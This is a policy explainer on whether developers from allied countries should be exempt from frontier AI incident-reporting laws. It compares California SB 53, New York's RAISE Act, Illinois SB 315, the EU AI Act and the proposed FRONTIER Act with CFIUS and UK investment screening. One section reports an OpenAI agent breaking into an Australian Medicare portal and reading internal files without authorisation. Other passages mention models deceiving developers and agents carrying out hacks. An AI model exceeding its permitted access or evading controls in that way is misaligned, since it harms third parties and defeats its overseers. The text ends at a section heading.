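# Exempting trusted countries and developers from frontier AI reporting duties

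## What frontier AI developers and acquirers must report today

Frontier AI reporting duties legally require developers of the most capable AI models to give a government information about those models, their risks and the incidents they cause. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted such duties since 2024, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. Lawmakers have to decide whether a company from a friendly state, such as a Canadian or Japanese laboratory, should owe the same reports as everyone else or get an exemption. A trusted country is one whose nationals or companies get lighter treatment under an official list or finding.

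The idea of exempting trusted countries and developers comes mostly from older laws on investment screening. These laws impose notification duties on acquirers, the people or companies that buy shares, control or key assets of a business. An acquirer must tell the government about a deal, usually before it closes. American investment screening already treats some investors from allied states more leniently. But a deal filing identifies a company's prospective owner, while a safety report describes what a model can do or has done, whoever owns it. An exemption that works for deal filings may therefore be a poor fit for safety reports.

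As of December 2026, the frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and the EU contain no exemption for developers from allied countries, and the Illinois law does not appear to contain one either.

### What developers report

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those operations are the arithmetic steps in training, including later fine-tuning, and their number is a rough proxy for capability.

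A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. The limit drops to 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a 72-hour limit, which Fisher Phillips counts among that bill's stricter features.

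Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and must file a second kind of report. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires them to send the same office, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use means the company's own staff or automated systems run the model, whether or not customers can. Both kinds of report go through a confidential channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

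New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January sets a much shorter deadline, giving a frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait to finish its own investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use of their models, unless the office agrees to another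 schedule.

New York's definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights without hurting anybody, the developer would not have to report the theft to New York as an incident. "Catastrophic" means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for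 later ones.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that they must report imminent danger to a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of internal-use risk, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

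Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notice that its model does not pose such a risk. The state laws have no close counterpart to this notice. Under them, crossing the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer but does not by itself trigger a report.

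Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities as appropriate. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt.

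| Law | Developers covered | Incident report | Other regular or one-off reports | Effect of a foreign home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Internal-use risk summary every three months | None in the text |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Quarterly internal-use summary; disclosure statement | None, but the model needs a link to New York |
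| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Above 10^26 operations; more duties for large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Regular internal-use summary | No sign of any |
| EU AI Act (in force) | General-purpose models, presumption at 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | Notice of crossing the threshold within two weeks | Adds a duty to appoint an EU representative |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Above 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Quarterly internal-use summary; disclosure statement | None in the text |

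### Whether the developer's home matters

New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated, in whole or in part, in New York State, wherever the developer is based. A laboratory in Toronto that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Manhattan must file the same incident reports as a laboratory in Brooklyn. If it keeps the model out of New York entirely, it has no duties under the Act, and neither would a Californian company that did the same. The Act's revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control with the developer, so a small American subsidiary of a large foreign group can count as a large frontier developer because of its parent's sales.

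California's statute has no such territorial clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers in California, so it may apply beyond the state's borders. It is unclear how far a California court would extend the law, but nothing in its wording gives a British developer lighter duties than a Chinese one.

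European law is the most explicit. Article 2 applies the AI Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are established inside or outside the Union. Under Article 54, a non-EU provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing such a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for the authorities and answers their requests. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. The duty applies equally to American, Japanese and Chinese companies, so a developer from an allied country reports more than a French one does.

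The laws contain exceptions, but none exempts developers for being from an allied country. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state and the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research computing project, but not the same research at a Canadian university. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, but not that of allied governments. The closest provision to an exemption for a foreign state is Article 2(4) of the AI Act, which exempts public authorities of non-EU countries that use AI systems under law enforcement or judicial cooperation agreements, provided they offer adequate safeguards. It does not exempt the companies that build the models.

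The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would shield developers from some liability if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would treat a developer that agrees to be bound by EU safety requirements as having met those conditions. A company from any country could take that route, because eligibility depends on which rules it accepts. Drafters modelled SB 315, the law Illinois did enact, largely on the California and New York acts, so it is unlikely to exempt developers from allied countries. The scope clause of the enrolled act would confirm whether it does.

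### Federal proposals, past and present

The federal government nearly imposed a reporting duty of its own. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of very large models. McDermott notes that Illinois's compute threshold mirrors the one in that order. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters that they had under way or planned within six months. Companies would then have answered questions about security, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests.

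The 2024 proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law, and individuals located in the United States. A foreign company with no American entity or staff would not have had to report, whether it came from a friendly country or a rival. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

Its most developed successor is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it:

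- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
- For a very large frontier developer the figures are more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion.

Under the federal bill's spending test, a laboratory with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in training costs over three years would be "large". California and New York would leave it in the lower tier because they look only at annual revenue. Many foreign challengers could fit that description, particularly those that rely on government funding or venture capital.

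Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers would send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and file an annual disclosure statement. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier, and the Under Secretary would receive the verifier's assessments at least every six months. The definition of an incident is wider than New York's because it includes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, whether or not anyone is injured.

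None of these tests depends on a developer's nationality. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any qualifying entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include a foreign laboratory that sells to American customers. The bill has no special rule for foreign developers and no list of trusted countries. National security can justify redacting a published report. It can also justify delaying publication when a company deploys a model in confidence, but the Under Secretary still receives the report at the time of deployment. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to base them on which developers present catastrophic risk. That power does not include waiving the duties for particular countries, so exempting allies would require amending the bill.

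The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it has not become law. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws it is aimed at. On November 19 Trahan released a new summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but the full text had not followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech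 Policy Roundup* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its two tests for coverage are more than $100 million in computing costs for training and at least $500 million in earnings from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

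### What acquirers must file

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews only transactions that involve a foreign person. Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS regulations require one in two situations, and the parties must then file at least 30 days before the deal closes.

A filing is mandatory if a foreign person acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive US business and a single foreign state holds 49 percent or more of the acquirer. Sensitive businesses include those that make critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure, or hold certain kinds of personal data on more than a million people. An AI company with a large consumer service may qualify because of its data alone.

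The second concerns technology. A filing is mandatory if the target makes or develops a critical technology that would need a US licence for export to the acquirer or to certain of its owners. Even a minority stake without control can be enough if it comes with a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. Because the test uses export control rules, the acquirer's country already affects whether a filing is mandatory. The same chip design might need a licence for buyers from some countries but not others.

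Buying into an AI developer does not automatically require a filing. Commerce added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export control list in January 2025, but announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Without such a control, whether the technology test covers a frontier developer depends on its other work, such as chip designs or controlled software, rather than on the size of its models. The penalty for failing to make a mandatory filing can be up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The regulations also waive mandatory filing for some "excepted investors" from allied states.

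Regulations under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 list AI among 17 sensitive areas of the economy. An acquirer must get government approval before it takes more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company that carries on listed activities in the UK. It must notify the government again to go above 50 percent, to reach 75 percent, or to gain enough votes to pass or block company resolutions. A notifiable deal that closes without approval is legally void, which is a harsher result than the American fine.

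The 2021 regulations define the AI area by purpose, covering companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. This probably includes a developer of general-purpose models that can read images and find software flaws. The definition does not depend on compute. Buying only assets, such as model weights, does not require notification, though ministers can call in the purchase for review. The duty to notify applies regardless of the acquirer's nationality, so a London investor who buys 30 percent of a London AI company within the definition must file the same notification as an investor from Paris or Beijing.

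## Deciding whether an exemption makes sense for a given report

Before choosing which countries to trust, a drafter needs to know what officials would do with the report. An exemption by nationality may make sense if their response would depend on the sender's home country. If they would have to do the same thing whoever sent the report, the exemption only deprives them of information.

A notification of an acquisition partly passes this test. Screening officials want to find buyers who might act for a hostile government, and the buyers' home country is some evidence of whether they would. But a company registered in Toronto can have owners in Beijing, and officials may learn about those owners only from the notification.

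An exemption does not make sense for a frontier developer's incident reports, because the danger they describe does not depend on who the developer is or where it is based. If a laboratory discovers that its model can break into hospital networks unaided, hospitals need the same warning whether the laboratory is in Tokyo or Shenzhen. If someone steals a model's weights, officials will care about the thief's nationality, but the developer's nationality does not affect what the thief can now do. And if a developer loses control of a model, the people whose systems it reaches face the same danger whoever trained it.

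*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law has them disclose evidence that government bodies can check. Exempting developers by nationality would leave a gap in that evidence unrelated to how risky their models are. The report also expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. On that view, the duty to report would depend on where the harm happens, regardless of where the developer is based.

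Whether to exempt summaries of internal-use risk is harder to decide. They concern models running on the developer's own systems, often in another country, where a regulator in New York or Sacramento can do little. If the developer's home government already receives the same summary, a second copy may add little. But a model in internal use can reach computers abroad, as one did in Australia in 2026.

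Developers notify the European Commission when a model crosses the EU's compute threshold simply to let it know which models may pose systemic risk. If allied developers didn't have to give this notice, the Commission would be unsure who was using the exemption, so even a generous exemption would probably need to replace the notice with a short registration.

Nationality might still matter to incident reports, because officials may expect a company from a friendly state to warn them even without a legal duty, which would make a mandatory report redundant.

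### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. There it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, and it read internal files without a password. This happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, still June 18 in the United States, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

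OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 29 days after that date and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff did not see it until the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

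OpenAI apparently had no duty to report to Australia, so an exemption for allied developers would have had no effect. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

American law probably did not require a report either. SB 53 was in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident is close to New York's, under which loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer can also trigger a report, but public accounts describe an attack on somebody else's server. The proposed FRONTIER Act has a wider definition that might have covered the breach. In that case, OpenAI would have reported to the Commerce Department in mid-August, and Australia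 would have found out only if American officials passed the report on.

Australia now plans its own reporting duty. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and told reporters that they included mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (an AI system taking actions its users did not intend), according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown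 after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

If legislation exempted developers from allied countries, OpenAI and Anthropic would both be exempt, because the United States is Australia's main military ally and would be on any plausible list. The law would then not cover the incident that prompted it.

The breach also suggests that a friendly company may not report promptly. OpenAI volunteered the information late, for reasons unrelated to nationality. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might not have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian government's monitoring had missed the breach, so only the developer was in a position to report it.

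Voluntary notice has since improved. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is as fast as most of the new laws would require. But this faster notice came after a public scandal and a summons to explain the first delay, and a government can't count on either every time.

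A legal duty to report would not have fixed everything, because the government itself failed to pass the report quickly from a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office. But a statute can at least name the office that receives reports, so developers don't have to guess where to send them.

### What screening records show about allied buyers

For acquisitions, however, officials can learn something from the buyer's home state. Britain's figures are the most useful because British law requires acquirers of every nationality to notify the government, which publishes outcomes by the acquirer's origin.

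Between April 2025 and March 2026 the British government received a record 1,324 notifications under the National Security and Investment Act, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). Of those they reviewed, officials cleared 95.6 percent without further action. They "called in" 60 deals for in-depth review, including six that nobody had notified. Nine reviews ended in a final order, which blocks a deal or attaches conditions to it, and only one of those orders blocked the deal.

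Acquirers linked to China accounted for 2 percent of accepted notifications but 30 percent of call-ins, while acquirers linked to the UK accounted for 72 percent of notifications and 52 percent of call-ins. That is roughly 18 call-ins to 25 notifications for Chinese-linked acquirers, and 31 to 890 for British-linked ones. An in-depth review was therefore about twenty times as likely for a Chinese-linked acquirer as for a British-linked one.

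Once officials opened a review, though, origin made little difference to the outcome. The table combines origin shares from Baker McKenzie with outcomes from Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). The counts are approximate because they are calculated from percentages, and one deal can appear in several rows.

| Acquirer linked to | Accepted notifications | In-depth reviews cleared | Final orders | Orders as share of completed reviews |
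|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 890 | about 25 | 5 | 17% |
| United States | about 350 | about 11 | 2 | 15% |
| China | about 25 | about 14 | 3 | 18% |
| All origins | 1,242 | 44 | 9 | 17% |

Similar results after deals were called in do not show that Chinese and American buyers are equally risky. Officials called in most of the Chinese-linked deals but only the most worrying few of the British ones, so the similarity may just mean that they chose well. There was about one order for every 175 American-linked notifications and one for every eight Chinese-linked notifications, though the government warned against drawing trends from so few orders.

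That ratio is the best evidence for exempting allied buyers, since nearly all of their filings end without an order. But the few that do result in orders make up a large share of all orders. Two of the nine orders involved American-linked acquirers and two involved German-linked ones, possibly in the same deals. An exemption covering both countries would have removed the duty to notify in at least two of the nine cases where the government decided it had to intervene.

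The government could still have called those deals in if it found them. Five of the nine orders concerned deals that officials had found themselves or that the parties had submitted for approval after the fact. Of the six un-notified deals that officials called in, three ended in an order. Market monitoring can find serious cases, but these figures don't measure how many it misses.

The British labels are also imprecise. A deal counts as "associated" with a country if either the immediate acquirer or the ultimate beneficial owners have their headquarters there, and the published data do not distinguish between the two cases. Some of the five UK-linked orders may therefore involve a British holding company with a foreign parent.

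Lawyers who handle these cases think the target now matters more than the buyer. Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, thinks the latest figures suggest that the government is looking less at the buyer's nationality and more at whether control of the target could create security concerns. A commentary on the previous year's figures, on the legal news site Mondaq, reached a similar view and noted that most call-ins involved investors from the UK and friendly states. If that reading is right, a list of trusted countries sorts deals by the buyer's nationality when the target matters more.

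Very little of this evidence concerns AI companies. The AI sector accounted for 7 percent of call-ins in 2025–26, or about four deals, and none of the nine final orders. A year earlier, it accounted for 21 percent of call-ins and about three orders. The government plans to narrow the sector's definition to the development and modification of advanced AI, and to exempt some internal reorganisations. Both changes would reduce filings based on what a deal involves, regardless of the buyer's nationality.

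American figures show where filings come from but show less about their outcomes. CFIUS accepts a full notice or a shorter filing called a declaration, which it assesses within 30 days. It reviewed 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025, according to *CFIUS at 50*, a summary of the annual report by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Chinese parties filed 33 notices, ahead of Japan with 23, the United Arab Emirates with 18 and Canada with 15. But China's total includes deals that the parties withdrew and filed again, and it ranks below the other three countries when each deal is counted once.

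Declarations come mostly from allies and partners. In 2025, Japanese investors filed 18, French investors 14, Singaporean investors 13, German investors 12, and South Korean and UK investors 11 each. Chinese investors filed less than 3 percent of declarations over the three years to 2025, which is at most ten out of 365. In 2025, CFIUS responded to 36 declarations by asking for a full notice. Even if every Chinese declaration was filed that year and drew such a request, at least 26 of the 36 came from investors in other countries. Officials evidently could not settle those cases on the short form, though a request for more information isn't a finding of danger.

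Allied buyers also dominate the deals most relevant to someone drafting AI reporting rules. CFIUS reviewed 166 transactions involving American critical technology companies in 2025, and the leading acquirers came from Japan, France, Israel, Germany and the UK. China accounted for eight. With a broad exemption for allies, CFIUS would no longer see much of the foreign buying in sensitive technology.

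Serious interventions are rarer and mostly concern China. In 2025, CFIUS attached conditions in connection with 25 notices, and parties abandoned seven deals after the committee found no acceptable way to resolve its concerns or the parties refused its terms. Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions since 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Nine of the acquirers had Chinese owners or backers. The other two were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Japan's Nippon Steel. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, but President Trump later allowed it under a national security agreement.

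So there is a reasonable case for requiring fewer routine deal filings from allied investors, as long as officials keep the power to review deals they learn about in other ways. But these figures don't measure whether an allied laboratory's models are safe.

### The case for relief, and the replies

Pressure to ease requirements by nationality has come mainly from investment policy. President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 directs CFIUS to make investment easier for allies and partners that keep a verifiable distance from foreign adversaries. In 2026 the Treasury proposed a Known Investor Program, which may streamline the CFIUS process for certain foreign investors that file often. Investors would qualify partly on their record with CFIUS.

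The US government has also pressed other governments over their rules for American technology companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. He wanted those measures removed, which goes further than exempting American companies.

The companies that would gain most from an Australian exemption did not ask for one at the October hearing. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting in Australia and other countries, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and Anthropic's regional policy head said his company was open to an Australian disclosure law. A company can easily support a duty in principle while apologising to a parliamentary committee, and may be less receptive to the details of a bill. Still, the companies' stated complaint was that they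 had no standard to follow.

Duplicated filing is probably the best argument for an exemption. From January 2027, a single serious incident could oblige a developer to report to one office each in California and New York, two in Illinois, and the EU's AI Office. The definitions and deadlines differ, and staff would be filling in forms while still trying to contain the problem. But an American laboratory faces the same three state laws as a Canadian one, so exempting the Canadian company would still leave other developers filing duplicate reports. Regulators could deal with the overlap directly by sharing reports.

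Finding incidents may cost more than reporting them. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for possible misalignment incidents. Once a company has found an incident and worked out what happened, sending a similar account to a second government should be cheap by comparison. One reason for caution about exemptions is that a developer that owed fewer reports could save a lot of money by cutting back on its searches.

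The screening figures offer some evidence that officials' time is scarce. In 2025–26, the British unit took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, up from seven the year before. CFIUS made 40 site visits to check that companies were meeting agreed conditions, down from 79, a fall that Kirkland & Ellis link to lapses in government funding. Removing hundreds of routine filings from trusted investors would free staff for harder cases.

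Frontier AI reporting duties cover few companies, so a regulator will receive far fewer reports than the 1,324 deal notifications Britain handled in a year. A period with many incidents could still strain a small office, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. Sorting reports by severity would help. Exempting American developers would remove most of the workload, but also most of the information.

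The clean record of allied investors also gives supporters some argument for exempting acquisitions, as the British numbers show, but not for exempting developers. OpenAI is from an allied country, and its agents broke into Australian government systems. Anthropic's agents have also carried out hacks, although the company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases like OpenAI's.

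A reciprocal exemption, in which each ally waives reports from the other's companies, is lopsided when nearly all the developers are in one country. Australia would give up reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the United States would waive duties for Australian frontier developers, of which there may be none. The United States would also have little to waive, because it has no general federal system for reporting dangerous AI behaviour. A smaller ally might still accept such a deal to ease other disputes. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes, for example, that Washington has already criticised Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. An exemption granted for that reason would be a trade concession, and it would leave Australia less informed about AI incidents.

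### Who would gain from an exemption

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use in training, so any count of models above 10^26 operations relies on outside estimates. The developers most often said to have trained models that large are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their strongest foreign competitors are mostly Chinese, and an American or European list of trusted countries is unlikely to include China. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are the best-known developers in other allied countries, but neither is likely to have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

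An American exemption for allied developers would cover very few companies today, perhaps none, so Congress or a state legislature would be writing a rule for future entrants. The rule might do little harm at first, but it would also bring little savings, and the legislature would have to revisit the list of exemptions just as those companies became important.

If the EU exempted American developers, most frontier developers would no longer have to report to it. The EU's lower presumption threshold of 10^25 operations covers more companies, including some European ones, but the most capable models would still be largely American. The AI Office would still receive reports from smaller European developers and any Chinese developers that sell in the EU, but not from the companies that make most of the models Europeans use. Australia would be in a similar position, with fewer domestic developers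 left to report.

Exempting foreign developers from AI reporting duties also puts domestic developers at a disadvantage, because they would still have to report. American investment screening mostly avoids this problem. American buyers have no obligations to CFIUS, so when the United States relaxes its rules for Australian or Canadian investors, it brings their treatment closer to what Americans already get.

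Two laboratories of equal size, one in Brooklyn and one in Toronto, might sell access to similar models in Manhattan. If New York exempted Canadian developers, only the Brooklyn laboratory would have to report incidents and, if it were large, send quarterly summaries and face penalties for omissions. Customers in Manhattan would bear the same risks from both. If British ministers exempted allied buyers from the duty to notify acquisitions, they would create a similar imbalance, since a London investor would still have to file but a New York investor would not.

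The Brooklyn laboratory could respond by moving to Toronto. How much it would need to move depends on how the exemption defines a developer's nationality. If a new registered office were enough, the move might take little more than paperwork, and the engineers, computers and customers would stay where they were. A stricter test would make the move more expensive, but it would also reward companies for taking real operations out of the state that most wants to oversee them.

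Legislators could limit the advantage by exempting only developers that owe an equivalent report at home. American developers in Australia would not currently qualify on the basis of US federal law, which requires no such report. Legislators could instead exempt domestic companies too, but then hardly any companies would have to report.

Relocation would be an especially awkward result for Australia. Its government wants AI companies to train models in the country, partly because it believes this would give authorities more access to frontier developers and more influence over them. If foreign companies were exempt and local ones were not, a developer could lose its exemption by setting up in Australia.

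## Choosing which countries to trust

A legislature that wanted to exempt allied developers would have to decide which countries count as allies, who makes that decision, and how to remove a country from the list. No frontier AI law contains a list it could copy. The United States has drawn up several lists for other purposes, but they include different countries. Japan was on a 2025 list of countries that could buy advanced American chips freely, but it isn't on the list that eases foreign investment in American companies. The United Arab Emirates moved from restricted export groups to a favoured one in July 2026.

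### The excepted states of investment screening

The shortest list is for acquisitions, where CFIUS recognises four "excepted foreign states": Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (US Treasury, *CFIUS Excepted Foreign States*). These four and the United States make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group. Investors from the four count as excepted investors only if they also pass tests on ownership and management.

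The Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted foreign state* (2020) sets a two-part test for states. First, the committee must identify the state as eligible, but the definition gives no criteria for eligibility. Second, the committee must find that the state has and effectively uses a robust process for analysing the national security risks of foreign investments and for coordinating with the United States. US Treasury's *Determination Regarding Excepted Foreign States* (2022) announced the first two such findings, for Australia and Canada.

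US Treasury's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?* gives the reasons for the first part. The committee picked Australia, Canada and the UK because they share intelligence with the United States and their defence industries are integrated with America's. It added New Zealand in January 2022 for reasons including intelligence sharing and collective defence.

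The committee chose its countries before it had checked their screening. Until February 13, 2023, a state needed to pass only the first part of the test. In January 2022, the committee approved Australia and Canada but not the UK. Akin Gump's *United Kingdom and New Zealand Will Remain Foreign Excepted States* points out that the UK had only just begun to use its new investment review powers. The committee postponed the deadline for the second part, the screening check, to February 2023. US Treasury (2023) announced that the UK and New Zealand had both passed. By then, British investors had had access to the relief for three years.

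The excepted-state relief covers only some investments that fall short of control, such as a small stake with a board seat. Congress extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to these investments in 2018 and told the committee to limit which foreign investors the extension covered. Treasury did this through the excepted-state list. Some commenters asked Treasury to apply the relief to purchases of control as well, but it refused and kept the committee's existing jurisdiction over those deals, according to US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020).

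Suppose a Canadian pension fund that qualifies as an excepted investor buys 8 percent of an American chip designer and gets a board seat. If the stake gives it no control, CFIUS has no jurisdiction. If the fund buys 60 percent, CFIUS can review the deal and the President can block it, but the fund does not have to file beforehand. Some real estate deals by qualifying investors are also exempt from review, according to FindKnowDo's *CFIUS Determines the UK and New Zealand Will Remain "Excepted Foreign States"*.

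The committee can remove a state with little procedure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determinations*, which covers the parallel list for real estate, lets it make a finding about a state's screening at any time and rescind the finding if it considers that "appropriate". The chairperson must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The provision sets no date for reviewing a state and no grounds for removing one. The real estate version also sets a lower standard, requiring only that a state has made "significant progress" towards a robust process.

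The committee has not removed any country from the list, and it has added none since New Zealand. Treasury says it limits the number of states because the status has significant implications for national security. The list therefore leaves out most of the allies that invest heavily in sensitive technology, including Japan, France, Israel and Germany.

Even a list of four countries has to define which territories it covers. Treasury's entry for the UK excludes the British Overseas Territories, such as the Cayman Islands, and the Crown Dependencies, such as Jersey. Many investment funds register in these two places.

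### The 18 allies of the Diffusion Rule

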